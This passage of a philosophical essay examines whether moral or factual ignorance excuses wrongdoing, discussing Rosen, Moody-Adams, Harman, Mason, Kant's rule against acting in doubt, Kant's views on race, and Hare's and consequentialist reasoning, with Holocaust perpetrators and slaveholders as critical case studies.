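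Zimmerman and Rosen apply the argument to moral ignorance as well. Suppose John knows what the button does and wants to hurt Mary, but grew up in a society where everyone assumes that men may harm women who threaten their manhood. According to the argument, he too has an excuse, unless his ignorance results from something like a knowing refusal to question what he had learned.

Rosen (1999) distinguished what a person could have known from what he is at fault for not knowing in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, an early statement of his view. In one example, Ed strays onto private land while walking in the woods. The town has a record of the boundaries, and someone has put a map of them in Ed's backpack without telling him. He could easily have found out that he was trespassing. But he watched for signs, as a reasonably careful walker would, and had no reason to look for a map, so he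 is not at fault.

This distinction is a problem for Herman's reply. She must show not only that a richer culture was available to the perpetrators, as the map was to Ed, but also that they had a reason to consult it. They did have a reason, because they were killing people, and Kretschmer, at least, knew that killing needs a justification. Ed had no such reason, since he was only going for a walk.

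Rosen's best-known example is an ancient slaveholder, a Sumerian lord who buys and sells people captured in battle or enslaved for defaulting on their debts. Everyone around him agrees that it is bad to be a slave, but nobody has ever objected to slavery on principle. Rosen thinks that only a moral genius could have seen that it was wrong, and contrasts the lord with Thomas Jefferson, who had no such excuse. Rosen grants that any rational being may be able to discover moral principles by reasoning, but argues that the same is true of Fermat's Last Theorem, and nobody blames Euler for failing to prove it.

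Rosen also took the argument much further. A woman might take a taxi that has stopped for someone waiting in the rain with two children, knowing she has no right to it but not thinking their interests count for much. Rosen suggests that she too is ignorant, because she is mistaken about how much other people matter. On this reasoning Landau, who noticed that he felt no pity, might also have been ignorant, and we would have to find some earlier fault before we could blame him.

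Most philosophers take results like this to show that the argument has gone wrong somewhere. But Pauer-Studer and Velleman warn against setting out to find the perpetrators guilty and then choosing an account of their actions to fit. They suggest that if the right account seems to excuse the perpetrators, we may need to revise our idea of culpability. They cite the philosopher Susan Neiman, who doubts that people's intentions should settle how we respond to their part in crimes on this scale. She thinks it does not matter that ordinary people did not really mean it when they took the thousands of steps that led to Auschwitz.

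The argument also has an internal difficulty, which the philosopher Alexander Guerrero identified. Harman illustrates it with Alice, who thinks there is an even chance that what she is spooning into Bob's coffee is cyanide. Alice does not know that it is, but we would not excuse her. So ignorance alone does not excuse anyone, although a false belief may. Harman adds that people who fail to inform themselves often have no false belief about whether they should. A doctor who forgets to check a patient's chart still believes that doctors ought to check charts. The comparison with Anne therefore gives us no reason to excuse her, even if she never did anything she believed to be wrong.

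This is a good objection, but it helps least where a whole society shares a belief. People there rarely doubt it, and many also think there is nothing left to find out.

### Choosing not to know

The American philosopher Michele Moody-Adams rejects the assumption that a culture can leave people unable to know that its practices are wrong. That assumption makes the Sumerian lord seem innocent. The usual evidence for it is that people did not know, but we would expect the same if they had preferred not to find out. Free Greeks benefited from slavery, which gave them a motive not to examine it closely.

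She calls such ignorance "affected". Benson's reply to her, *Culture and Responsibility*, quotes her definition, on which affected ignorance involves choosing not to know something morally important that one could easily know. Wieland treats it as the same thing as wilful or motivated ignorance and traces the idea back at least to Thomas Aquinas. *You Oughta Know*, a recent article on whether morality can require people to know certain things, gives the example of Erica, who loves her designer heels. She suspects something is wrong with how they were made, but avoids reading about the sweatshop in case her conscience stops her from wearing them.

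People can avoid the truth without realising it. Someone who always finds a reason not to read about sweatshops may sincerely think he is just busy. He has never acted against his own judgement, so the regress argument would excuse him, but Moody-Adams would not. Kretschmer may have avoided the truth in this way. In October 1942 he told his wife that he did not want to think about the killings any more, although he also said that thinking about them had convinced him they were necessary.

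Moody-Adams also argues that customs survive only because individuals keep choosing to follow them, so blaming the culture instead of those individuals is unhelpful. She thinks people who blame the culture tend to deceive themselves. They find it easier to excuse their ancestors, and they forget that ordinary, decent people can do terrible things.

Benson agrees that people are to blame for their ignorance more often than we usually admit, but he thinks Moody-Adams overstates her case. Aristotle had every reason to leave the subject of slavery alone, but he examined it, considered objections, and concluded that some slavery was natural. Benson thinks Aristotle may have been unable to do better. An aristocrat never worked beside slaves and probably knew few of them well, so he saw little evidence of what they were capable of.

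Affected ignorance fits even less well with another of Benson's examples, a man born into Greek slavery who partly accepts it. He learned from childhood to regard slavery as a fact of life. Before he could criticise it, he would have to see it as something that people had set up and could change. Benson argues that what matters is whether we could fairly expect him to know that slavery was wrong, and that we could not, even if he was strictly able to work it out. We can still hold him responsible for other things he does.

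Benson is right about the slave. His defence of Aristotle is weaker because Aristotle, unlike the Sumerian lord, knew of objections to slavery. Aristotle did not ignore them, but someone who investigates a practice he benefits from and concludes that it is justified may have been less careful than he thought.

In *Inabilities, Excuses and Exemptions*, Botting (2015) agrees with Moody-Adams that inability does not generally excuse people, but he does not think this has anything to do with affected ignorance. He argues that people have responsibilities because they belong to certain collectives and take part in their activities. This seems right for Landau, who volunteered for his unit, but not for someone born into slavery.

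Other philosophers blame people whose ignorance comes from a vice, such as arrogance or laziness. William FitzPatrick's example is Mr Potter, a businessman who considers his ruthless methods merely aggressive because he has never taken criticism of them seriously. *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance* extends this explanation to ignorance that a whole culture shares. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neil Levy objects that Mr Potter does not regard his dismissiveness as a vice and so, from his own point of view, has no reason to change. Levy concludes that we cannot reasonably expect him to.

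### Does moral ignorance excuse at all?

Harman thinks FitzPatrick makes ethics sound too easy, because many people have thought hard about a moral question, listened to the other side and still reached the wrong answer. In one of her examples, a businessman is troubled when his brother calls his practices ruthless. He discusses them at length with his brother and others, and decides that companies that maximise profits are best for the economy. In another, a man from a Mafia family has learned to be loyal only to his family, and kills a shop owner who won't pay for protection. Harman asks us to suppose that neither man has been careless or avoided the truth. If only carelessness or avoidance makes ignorance culpable, neither is to blame, which she finds deeply implausible.

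Harman proposes instead that people have a moral obligation to believe the moral truths relevant to their actions, and that they can be to blame for failing to believe them even if they handled the evidence responsibly. She draws on Nomy Arpaly's view that an act is blameworthy when it results from caring too little about what matters morally, and extends it to beliefs. Believing that an act is wrong because it hurts someone is one way of caring about that person's pain. So the man who kills the shop owner, and sees nothing wrong with it, does not care enough about the life he is taking, even though his upbringing explains why. Harman accepts that he was unlucky in that his circumstances made him, in some respects, a bad person.

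Rosen thinks it is unfair to blame people for doing what they blamelessly believe to be permissible. Matthew Talbert, who holds a view like Harman's, replies that it is not unfair to blame someone who has deliberately harmed us. Such a person treats our interests as if they did not matter, whether or not we could have expected him to know better. But blame often involves harsh treatment, and many philosophers think that people deserve harsh treatment only if it was reasonable to expect better of them. The two sides may be partly talking about different things. Harman and Talbert are mainly concerned with what an action reveals about a person, whereas Rosen asks whether we may hold the action against him.

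Harman makes an exception that matters especially for people who share a false belief. If a blameless false belief about a non-moral matter leads someone to a false moral belief, her moral mistake does not show that she cares too little. The surgeon who operated on newborns without adequate anaesthetic might qualify, since he would have taken their pain seriously if he had believed they felt it. But this exception should excuse only what the false belief would have justified had it been true, so it could not excuse Kretschmer.

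### When the fact is part of the norm

To use Harman's exception, we need to tell factual ignorance from moral ignorance. Philosophers can stipulate which kind an example involves. Rosen describes Smith, an American father in 1952 who saves for his sons to go to college but not for his daughters. Asked why, Smith would answer, "because they're girls", as if that were obviously enough. Rosen stipulates that this attitude does not rest on bad science or bad religion, so Smith's mistake is purely moral.

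Few real fathers were so simple. A real father might also have believed that his daughters would marry young, have no use for a degree, or struggle with the work. He might not have known which of these beliefs, if any, was his reason. Herman's word "quasi-empirical" suits such beliefs because people treat them as facts about girls but seldom check them as they would other facts.

One way to tell whether the father's mistake was factual or moral is to ask what he would do if a daughter got better marks than her brothers and wanted to be an engineer. If he would find the money to send her to college, his mistake was largely factual. If he would say that college is not for girls, his beliefs about her ability were not really his reason for refusing.

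This may show what kind of mistake he made, but it does not settle whether he is to blame. People's factual beliefs and lapses of memory can also show a lack of concern. Angela Smith argues that forgetting a friend's birthday can show that someone does not care enough about the friend. A father who decides on very little evidence that his daughter would do badly at college has made a factual mistake, but he might have wanted better evidence before deciding the same about a son. Harman excuses only people who are blameless for their factual beliefs. So even if she is right about moral ignorance, she still needs an account of when people are to blame for getting the facts wrong, which is the question the regress argument began with.

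### People outside the moral community

Elinor Mason (2024), in *Replies to Driver, Johnson King and Markovits*, is more interested in how deep people's moral ignorance goes than in how they became ignorant. Most people who make moral mistakes still share a basic moral framework with the rest of us. Her example is an otherwise wonderful aunt who is a bit homophobic. We can blame such people in the ordinary way because they should have known better. Mason means that they could have reached a better answer from starting points they already accepted, if they had tried harder. Laziness or bitterness may have stopped them.

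A few people have never glimpsed that framework. One example is JoJo, a character invented by the philosopher Susan Wolf. His father, a sadistic dictator, raises JoJo to share his values. Years of education might bring JoJo into the moral community, but he could not get there alone however hard he tried. Mason thinks we can blame him only in a detached way, which roughly means judging him to be bad without expecting him to see it.

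Mason's account strengthens Herman's reply because it considers what the perpetrators themselves already accepted. Herman referred to the culture around them, which some of them may hardly have known. Major Trapp could expect the bombing of German women and children to move his men only if they already thought it was terrible to kill women and children, and they could have reasoned from that belief.

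Mason thinks some cases have no clear answer. She regards Huckleberry Finn, who helps a slave escape while believing that he is stealing from the owner, as a borderline member of the moral community. She says the same may be true of a society moving from one morality to another, and she has no firm view about how to judge such a society. Nazi Germany might count as one, at least for people as young as Landau was when he joined the movement.

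Her standard is also harder to apply when a person's starting points include a false belief about the world. The surgeon could have thought about his duties to newborns indefinitely and still reached the same answer. Trying harder would have helped him only if it had led him to look for new evidence.

### Two slaveholders

Comparing two people who hold the same false belief shows most clearly how much the evidence matters. Two imaginary slaveholders, Amos and Boyd, both think that the people they enslave could not look after themselves if freed. Amos has never met a freed slave, and all the neighbours and books he knows support his belief. Boyd lives in a town where freed people keep shops. Someone has given him the autobiography of a man who escaped from slavery, but he puts it in a drawer because he is sure that such books are full of lies.

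Rosen would excuse Amos. He would blame Boyd only if Boyd believed, as he closed the drawer, that he ought to read the book, or if his contempt for such books came from an earlier act he knew was wrong. If neither is true, Boyd has as good an excuse as Amos, because he is so sure of himself. This is hard to accept. Moody-Adams would say that Boyd has chosen not to know something he could have learned in an afternoon. Mason could add that Boyd buys his bread from people who are plainly looking after themselves, so he already has what he needs to reach a better answer.

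Harman's view suggests asking what the belief would justify if it were true. If some people really could not look after themselves, someone would have to look after them, but nobody would be entitled to whip them or sell their children. Amos and Boyd are both to blame if they do these things, whatever their evidence. The difference in their evidence matters only to whether we blame them for refusing to set people free, a refusal each of them thinks is kind. Amos may have an excuse for refusing, but Boyd does not.

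But it is hard to imagine an Amos with no contrary evidence at all. Benson notes that Greek slaveholders relied on slaves to cook and look after children, which people cannot do well unless they are cooperative and trustworthy. If Amos does the same, he leaves his children every day with a woman he believes could not take care of herself. The surgeon had less chance to notice his mistake during an operation because he had given the baby a drug that kept it from crying.

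## Does a duty to be certain before acting prevent the error?

Boyd never asked how sure he was entitled to be, but Kant thought that anyone who may be about to do wrong has to ask. In *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason* (1793), he held that nobody may do anything that risks being wrong, and he considered this too obvious to need proof. He quoted the Roman writer Pliny the Younger: *quod dubitas, ne feceris*, "do not do what you doubt". Kant did not require people to know whether every possible act is right or wrong, but he did require them to be certain that the particular thing they are about to do is not wrong.

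Kant contrasted this rule with probabilism, a doctrine he associated with the Jesuits, which lets people act on the mere opinion that an act may well be right. Di Giulio (2024) explains in *Between Faith and Judgement* that medieval writers used "probable" to mean supported by good enough reasons, rather than likely, and that probabilists often relied on the approval of respected experts. Timmermann notes in *Quod dubitas, ne feceris* that a very permissive version required the support of only one authority, even if all the others disagreed. A magistrate surrounded by learned men who believed in witches could easily meet that standard.

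### The inquisitor

Kant's example is an inquisitor who firmly believes what his church teaches. He has to judge a man charged with unbelief, who is otherwise a good citizen, and he thinks God permits or even commands him to put unbelievers to death. Kant argues against him as follows:

1. It is certain that killing a person for his religious faith is wrong, unless God has ordered it in some extraordinary way.
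2. The inquisitor knows of such an order only from historical documents. People wrote them, handed them down and interpreted them, and any of these people could have made a mistake.
3. He therefore cannot be certain that God gave the order.
4. If he condemns the man, he risks doing something extremely wrong, so he acts without conscience.

Kant thought that even someone who believed God had spoken to him directly could be mistaken. He applied this to Abraham, who believed that God had told him to kill his son.

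The inquisitor can accept this argument without giving up his religion. He only has to notice how he came by one of his beliefs. Kretschmer could have done the same, because his belief in a Jewish war against Germany came from propaganda. Kant's rule would also have required him to stop taking part in the shootings until he had settled his doubts about them.

However, the inquisitor might not accept the first step. If he thinks that heresy spreads from person to person and sends everyone who adopts it to hell, he would say that he was killing the man to protect the neighbours, not because of the man's faith. Kant could reply that this belief about hell also depends on old documents. But Kant could not say the same about the surgeon's belief that newborns barely feel pain, which came partly from neurological studies. Science is fallible too, but a surgeon who refused to act on fallible beliefs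 could never operate on anyone.

### What conscience can judge

In his lectures of the 1770s and 1780s, Kant taught that conscience judges what people do and can be wrong. From 1791 he called an erring conscience "an absurdity". Knappik and Mayr (2019), in *An Erring Conscience is an Absurdity*, argue that he had changed his mind about what conscience judges. On his later view, a person's reason decides whether an act is right and can be mistaken. Her conscience judges whether she has examined the question with proper care.

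Knappik and Mayr give the example of a soldier whose officer orders him to imprison civilians. The soldier normally ought to obey, but he knows that the officer may have no authority to give this order and that it will cause serious harm. If he obeys without settling these questions, he has not made a moral judgement in Kant's sense, even if he tells himself he has, and he can recognise this through his conscience.

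Knappik and Mayr's defense of the claim that conscience cannot err depends on how they define certainty. In the sense they think Kant needs, a person is certain of something if, as far as she can tell, reason requires her to accept it. Someone who is aware of a doubt, even as a vague unease, is not certain in this sense, so she cannot be wrong when she finds that she is uncertain. If she looks for doubts and continues to find none as she thinks about it, she is certain. Similarly, they count an examination as careful if it is careful as far as she can tell, because she may have missed something through no fault of her own.

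These definitions make Kant's claim defensible, but they remove much of the protection it seemed to offer. As Knappik and Mayr acknowledge, a person can be certain in this sense of something false, and can be mistaken about whether she considered everything available to her. The surgeon could examine his conscience before every operation and find nothing wrong.

An inquisitor could be in the same position if his upbringing had left him with no doubts. Kant did not allow for this, and wrote that we could tell the inquisitor to his face that he could not have been quite certain. Knappik and Mayr suggest reading this as a claim that self-deception has limits, and that nobody with another person's life in his hands could silence every doubt. They accept that people can do so when less is at stake.

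This seems too optimistic about killers, because Kretschmer overcame his doubts. People can lose their doubts by investigating them or by getting used to ignoring them, and may feel equally certain either way.

Kant was aware of part of this problem. According to Di Giulio, he thought that conscientiousness requires truthfulness as well as caution, and a truthful person does not claim, even to herself, to be more convinced than she is. Kant observed that people pretend to be convinced and that this dishonesty gradually produces a real belief. But once someone believes what she used to pretend to believe, she can truthfully say that she believes it, so examining her conscience could have revealed the pretence only before the belief became real.

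Kant also proposed a test of how convinced someone really is. A teacher of religious doctrine should ask himself whether he would dare to assert it before God, at the risk of losing everything he valued. Kant expected even the boldest to tremble. The test is useful for an inquisitor because he normally risks only other people's lives. But many people have died for false beliefs, so the test would presumably not stop everyone who holds one.

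### Kahn's three ways to close the gap

In *The Interconnection of Willing and Believing in Kant's and Kantian Ethics*, Kahn describes three ways a Kantian could close the gap between passing Kant's test and conforming to universal law, and finds some support for each in Kant's writings.

One way is to deny that people make moral mistakes. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* Kant wrote that what duty is, "is plain of itself to everyone". If that is true, people can see directly whether a maxim conforms to universal law. But Kant later admitted that he could be wrong about whether something was a duty. Even with a perfect grasp of duty, the surgeon could have been wrong about whether newborns feel pain.

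A Kantian could instead hold that people are innocent if they act on their conscience. Kant wrote that nothing more can be required of them as far as guilt is concerned. Kahn's account makes conscience infallible about less than Knappik and Mayr's does. He compares the infallible part to the bell on a microwave. It signals that a person has consulted her own reason, but not what she concluded or whether she took enough care. On either interpretation, a clear conscience settles only whether she is guilty.

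The third way is a compromise. Kant said in his lectures that nobody can be innocently mistaken about natural obligations, because everyone can know them by reason. People can be innocently mistaken about other obligations, which Kahn calls acquired, such as not chewing with one's mouth open in a restaurant. His example for natural obligations is Himmler and his SS officers, whom Himmler praised in a speech for having remained "decent fellows" among hundreds of corpses. Himmler also described a narrow path between becoming heartless and having a nervous breakdown. Kahn thinks someone who talks this way knows he is doing wrong. But he concedes that Himmler would have compared himself to a judge who finds it painful to condemn a guilty man. People can feel reluctant to do their duty as well as to commit a crime, so the speech is weak evidence that Himmler knew he was doing wrong.

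This compromise is the most plausible of the three when applied to mass murder, and it resembles Herman's distinction between defective and invalid rules. However, Kant said that it is very difficult to tell natural obligations from acquired ones. People can also know a natural obligation without realising that it applies, like the surgeon, who knew that he must not torture babies.

### How certain is certain enough?

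Suppose an official is deciding whether to kill someone he believes is a murderer who will kill again. He could err by killing her when she is innocent or by holding back when she is guilty. Let *p* be his confidence that killing her is justified, and suppose that killing wrongly is 99 times as bad as holding back wrongly. The expected harm is then 99 × (1 − *p*) if he kills her and *p* if he holds back, so killing her has the lower expected harm only if he is more than 99% confident.

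Kant did not propose any such calculation. He would have thought 99% too low, because someone who is 99% confident knows he may be doing wrong. Still, the numbers help show when caution works.

A duty to be certain before acting works well when a conviction depends on several claims. Suppose the magistrate is 99.9% sure that there are witches who kill, and 95% sure that this woman is one if they exist. He should then be about 95% sure that she has killed by witchcraft, so he must spare her. The inquisitor has to believe that God gave the command, that someone recorded it correctly, that copyists preserved it, that the church interprets it correctly and that it covers this man. If he is 99% sure of each claim, given the ones before it, he should be only about 95% sure of all five.

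A duty to be certain before acting fails when a person is too confident. An indoctrinated official might be 99.9% sure that killing is justified. If killing wrongly is 100 times as bad as holding back wrongly, the expected harm is about 0.1 for killing and about 1 for holding back, so he would conclude that he should kill. To stop him, killing wrongly would have to count as at least 999 times as bad, or 9,999 times for someone who was 99.99% sure. His confidence is also poor evidence of the truth if it comes from neighbours who all learned the same thing from the same people.

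People can have false beliefs about the stakes too. Kretschmer thought the survival of his people depended on the killing. If holding back wrongly is ten times as bad as killing wrongly, the threshold for killing falls to 1 in 11, or about 9%. Someone who is frightened enough can therefore justify killing on a weak suspicion and still think he has been careful. Kant's own rule is better here because it does not weigh the two risks against each other. Under it, anyone who doubts whether he may kill must not do it, however great he thinks the danger is.

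Caution is most valuable when an act cannot be undone, as with an execution. If the magistrate imprisons the woman and people later stop believing in witches, somebody can let her out. But a magistrate who is 99.9% sure of her guilt will see little point in waiting. A law against executing anyone would protect her better, because it would not depend on how sure he was.

### When holding back does harm

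Kant's rule seems to forbid almost everything, since people can rarely be certain that they are doing the right thing. Timmermann gives the example of a drowning friend. I know I ought to save him, but not whether to call the coastguard, fetch an Olympic swimmer I know or jump in myself. If I may not do anything I have doubts about, I will do nothing and he will drown.

Timmermann argues that Kant's rule covers only acts that might violate somebody's rights, because that is what the German words *recht* and *unrecht*, translated as "right" and "wrong", concern in this passage. The rule therefore doesn't apply to choosing whom to help or how. Under it, a juror who doubts that a defendant is guilty must not convict. Timmermann suggests that the rule may work because strict duties of this kind forbid acts and are not supposed to conflict, so a person in doubt can always comply by refraining.

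This makes the rule reasonable, but it also means the rule does not prevent harm by omission. Smith, the father who saved for his sons' education but not his daughters', may have violated nobody's rights, so he could obey the rule without ever questioning his beliefs about girls. If the surgeon became unsure whether the baby could feel pain and whether an anaesthetic would kill it, he might wrong the baby by operating with or without the drug. He could avoid both risks by refusing to operate, but the baby would then die of its heart condition.

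What people count as holding back also depends on how they have learned to see their situation. Amos thinks of freeing the people he enslaves as a dangerous step, and of keeping them as leaving things alone, so if he has doubts, he will probably keep them enslaved. Someone who thought the enslaved people had a right to leave would see that holding them is something Amos does to them every day, and that his doubts are a reason to stop. The rule favours freeing them only if Amos already suspects that they have this right.

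### Did Kant's principles correct his beliefs about race?

Kant's views about race are a good test, because he had the principles, the rule of caution and access to contrary evidence. In *Kant's Second Thoughts on Race*, Kleingeld (2007) describes an essay Kant published in 1788, the same year as the *Critique of Practical Reason*. The essay claimed that people from Africa and India lacked a "drive to activity" and ranked Native Americans lowest among the races. It also cited with approval an attack on a proposal to free black slaves. Yet the moral principles Kant published in those years were about all human beings.

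He had good reason to doubt these claims. Johann Gottfried Herder, whose work Kant reviewed in 1785, had described the culture and strength of Native Americans. Georg Forster, who had spent three years sailing around the world with Captain Cook, objected in print that Kant was making the facts fit his theory. Kant wrote the 1788 essay as a reply, but according to Kleingeld he did not address the many empirical difficulties Forster raised.

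The attack on freeing slaves came from James Tobin, a merchant who said that freed slaves all became tramps. Lu-Adler (2022), in *Kant and Slavery*, points out that Kant knew Tobin was in a public dispute with James Ramsay, an abolitionist clergyman. Kant was still willing to endorse a defence of slavery on the word of one side. Five years later, he argued that the inquisitor should not kill a man on the strength of fallible testimony. He may not have thought that this rule applied to his endorsement, since he was writing about slaves rather than owning them.

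Philosophers disagree about how Kant could hold these beliefs together with his principles. Mills, in *Kant and Race, Redux*, argues that Kant regarded some human beings as "sub-persons" rather than full persons. On this view there was no contradiction, because his principles fully protected only white people. Mills thinks Kant could not have missed such an obvious contradiction. *Race, Culture and the Horizons of Agency* supports Mills, arguing that Kant's remarks about culture imply that Black people and Indigenous Americans cannot set their own ends. Kleingeld replies that Kant called all rational beings persons, counted every human being as rational, and explicitly classed all the races as human. She concludes that he contradicted himself.

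Lucy Allais, whose view Lu-Adler discusses, also accepts that Kant contradicted himself. She thinks his own moral psychology can help explain how he "failed to see" it. Such a failure seems more likely than Mills allows, because intelligent people can miss an obvious contradiction if they never compare the two beliefs, and Kant thought that people are prone to deceive themselves. Kleingeld's textual evidence is also strong. But on either interpretation, Kant's principles failed to correct him. Either his false beliefs determined whom the principles protected, or he held both the beliefs and the principles for years without noticing that they conflicted.

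Kleingeld adds that racism can influence a theory even if its basic principles do not mention race, because racism affects which problems the philosopher thinks are worth discussing. In the 1780s Kant did not criticise the enslavement of non-white people. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) he introduced cosmopolitan right, which governs how states and foreign individuals may treat each other, and used it to condemn European conquests overseas. His drafts for that work also criticise the slave trade. Kleingeld concludes that Kant gave up his racial hierarchy sometime between 1792 and 1795.

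Lu-Adler denies that Kant ever became a racial egalitarian. She argues that his later passages about slavery mostly concern other questions, such as whether a person can sell himself by contract or lose his freedom as punishment for a crime. In 1797 Kant mentioned black slaves as an example of traded goods without objecting. She thinks he criticised the slave trade because it could worsen conflicts among European powers. His essays on race were also reprinted until 1799, with the racist remarks unchanged. Kleingeld still holds, in *Anti-Racism and Kant Scholarship*, that Kant retracted his racial hierarchy.

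Kant had certainly changed his mind about something, because in 1784 he had written that Europe would probably one day make laws for the other continents. But he could have come to oppose conquest without deciding that the races were equal, so Lu-Adler is right that this evidence is indirect. *Kant's Racism as a Philosophical Problem* (2023) is more pessimistic about the principles themselves, and argues that Kant's moral egalitarianism is too thin to be much use against racism.

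Even if Kleingeld is right that Kant gave up his racial hierarchy, he kept it for at least seven years after he published the *Groundwork*, and he never explained the change. She thinks the most likely reason is that he was rethinking his political theory after the French Revolution. In that case his principles may have helped, but only after political events had led him to ask how Europeans were treating non-Europeans.

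## Do other ways of moral reasoning do better?

Kant's case suggests that a person can hold good principles for years without using them to correct his false beliefs. Pauer-Studer and Velleman aimed their argument at Kantian ethics, but they believe it applies to other kinds of moral reasoning too. Whatever method people use, they have to describe their situation before they can judge it, and they learn how to describe it from their society. Pauer-Studer and Velleman left the details for others to work out.

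### Changing places

R. M. Hare, a British moral philosopher, developed a version of the golden rule in *Freedom and Reason* (1963). He thought that anyone who says a person ought to do something must say the same about every situation exactly like it, including those in which the speaker is on the receiving end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives one of his examples. A owes money to B, who owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. B may simply decide to have A locked up. But if B claims that he *ought* to do so, he accepts a principle by which C ought to lock him up too, which he is unlikely to want. The argument works even if B has no debts, because he must also accept the principle for a hypothetical case in which he has them.

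Hare admitted that this would not move a fanatic, who cares more about an ideal than about his own interests. *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008) describes a Nazi who is perfectly consistent because he is so committed to the cause that he would prescribe his own extermination if he turned out to be a Jew. Hare's chapter on such people, *Toleration and Fanaticism* (1963), uses a liberal's case against a fascist to show how far moral reasoning can go.

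Hare also held that no statement of fact entails an "ought", so no facts about Jews could logically force the fanatic to give up his ideal. But someone who wants Jews dead because he thinks they are plotting to destroy Germany loses that reason when he learns that there is no plot.

A Nazi of this kind can pass Hare's test without being a fanatic. He can say, "If I were plotting to wipe out a nation, people ought to stop me", and most of us would agree with that. When he imagines himself in the other person's position, his false belief leads him to imagine himself as a plotter.

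He would do better to ask what ought to happen if he, with the life he has actually led, turned out to have Jewish parents. He knows that he has never plotted against Germany, so in that case at least one Jew would not have done so. He would then have to explain why his belief about Jews was false of him but true of all the others. He could still answer that race determines what people are really like, whatever they remember doing, but he would at least have had to defend the belief. This approach doesn't help the surgeon who operated on newborns without adequate anaesthetic, because he cannot remember what being a newborn was like.

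Hare later tried to deal with the fanatic as well. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he argued that anyone who asks what ought to be done must give equal weight to the preferences of everyone affected, as if they were her own. An ideal counts only as one more preference. The Nazi's wish for a world without Jews is then weighed against his victims' wish to live, and it will almost certainly lose. The reference article *Hare, Richard M. (1919–2002)* remarks drily that he invented a "conceptual truth" to dispose of the fanatic, namely that if I suppose I am somebody else, I already take on his wishes. When I suppose that I am Napoleon, for example, I must give some weight to his wish to win at Waterloo. It is hard to believe that the meaning of the word "I" commits anyone to that.

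Hare's revision may even make things worse where a whole community is mistaken, because it counts preferences that rest on false beliefs. If five hundred terrified villagers want to kill a woman they believe is a witch, all their wishes weigh against hers. Someone who knew there were no witches could exclude those wishes, but the villagers do not know this.

### Adding up the consequences

Hare's later theory is a form of consequentialism, the view that people should judge acts by their results. Suppose officials are deciding whether to expel 100 people from their country. They think the group is preparing an attack and that expelling them has a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives. To be fair to the 100, they count each expulsion as being as bad as a death. They calculate an expected benefit of 0.5 × 1,000 − 100 = 400 lives, so they go ahead.

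In fact nobody is preparing an attack, so the officials have saved no one and done harm equivalent to 100 deaths. Their arithmetic was correct, and they gave everyone's interests equal weight. The false belief entered their calculation as a probability, and they did not need to hold it confidently, since they would have gone ahead at anything over 10%. If they had counted an expulsion as only a tenth as bad as a death, 1% would have been enough.

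However, consequentialists have a reason to check their facts. Suppose the officials could find out beforehand whether the expulsion would save anyone. They think there is a 50% chance that it would, in which case they would go ahead and gain 900 lives. Otherwise they would leave the 100 people alone and lose nothing. Checking first therefore has an expected benefit of 0.5 × 900 = 450 lives, 50 more than acting at once. If *p* is the probability they start with, checking is worth 100 × (1 − *p*) lives to them.

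| Believed chance of saving 1,000 | Expected benefit of expelling at once | Expected benefit of checking first | What checking seems to be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 450 | 50 |
| 90% | 800 | 810 | 10 |
| 99% | 890 | 891 | 1 |

In every row, checking would actually have spared all 100 people. But the surer the officials are, the less they expect to gain from checking. If they are 99% sure, and think two people might die if they wait a week, they will not wait. They could ask how they reached their estimate, as Kant wanted the inquisitor to do, but this would seem worth the time only if they already doubted the estimate a little.

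A consequentialist might reply that officials should not make such calculations. Hare distinguished critical thinking, in which people work out which principles would do the most good, from intuitive thinking, in which they follow fairly simple principles they have already learned. Officials have often been wrong about the danger from unpopular minorities, so they might do more good by never expelling people for what other members of their group may do. That rule would have saved the 100 from expulsion whatever the officials believed. But it is hard to get people to adopt the rule once they believe in the attack, because they will think it will lead to hundreds of deaths. It therefore works best if they accepted it before they became afraid.

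Pauer-Studer and Velleman's example of consequentialist reasoning gone wrong comes from Auschwitz. Ernst B., an SS doctor whom Lifton interviewed, said that the doctors there saw their task as balancing healing and killing, so that enough prisoners could work and the camp stayed free of epidemics. When diarrhoea spread through a block, they could consider it ethical to send everyone in it to the gas chambers, because this served the balance.

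The doctors left out the loss to the people they killed, which no consequentialist may do. Some of them had an answer to this too, because they believed the prisoners would die anyway. Anyone who believes this can include the deaths in his calculation and still give them almost no weight.

### Finding the mean

Aristotle taught that a virtue lies between two vices, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness. Kretschmer thought he was finding the "right balance" in much the same way. People usually locate the extremes by looking at the people around them, so a false belief they all share can change where they place the virtue.

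Suppose a village suspects ten women of witchcraft. The harshest judge wants to burn all ten, and the most lenient wants to burn only the two with the worst reputations. A third judge, who dislikes both cruelty and weakness, settles on five. If the harshest judge then demands burning the women's daughters as well, the third judge can burn all ten women and feel more moderate than before. The right number is zero, but he could practise moderation all his life without reaching it, because no one in the village is considering it.

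Aristotle did not think people could find the mean by averaging their neighbours' opinions. He also said in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that some actions, including theft, adultery and murder, have no mean because no amount of them is right. But the judge would agree with Aristotle and continue the executions, because he thinks the people he is executing are murderers.

Many modern philosophers who admire Aristotle describe virtue as a trained ability to see what a situation requires. Vaccarino Bremner objects that this leaves people with no way to criticise their own training. She quotes Jonathan Dancy, who thought that moral education is the key and that there is no real remedy for people who are past educating. John McDowell thought that someone with the wrong upbringing would need something like a conversion to see things correctly, and admitted that it is not obvious how to think of this.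 The villager who grew up among witch-hunters is in this position. If his training caused his mistake, he can't find it by applying the same training more carefully.

### Sympathy

Perhaps feelings are safer, because people do not learn all of them from their society. Jonathan Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, asked what happens when sympathy, meaning every sort of fellow-feeling, conflicts with a bad morality. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is helping Jim escape slavery by raft. As they get close to freedom, Huck's conscience torments him for wronging Jim's owner, who never harmed him. When Jim says that he will steal his own children out of slavery if he cannot buy them, Huck is horrified and sets off in a canoe to turn him in. Then Jim calls him the best friend he has ever had, and Huck feels sick. When two men hunting runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black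 or white, Huck tries to tell the truth but cannot, and says that Jim is white.

Bennett points out that all of Huck's arguments are for betraying Jim. Huck has only a feeling against it, which he mistakes for weakness. Kretschmer also mistook his horror for weakness, but he set out to overcome it, whereas Huck gave in to his feeling.

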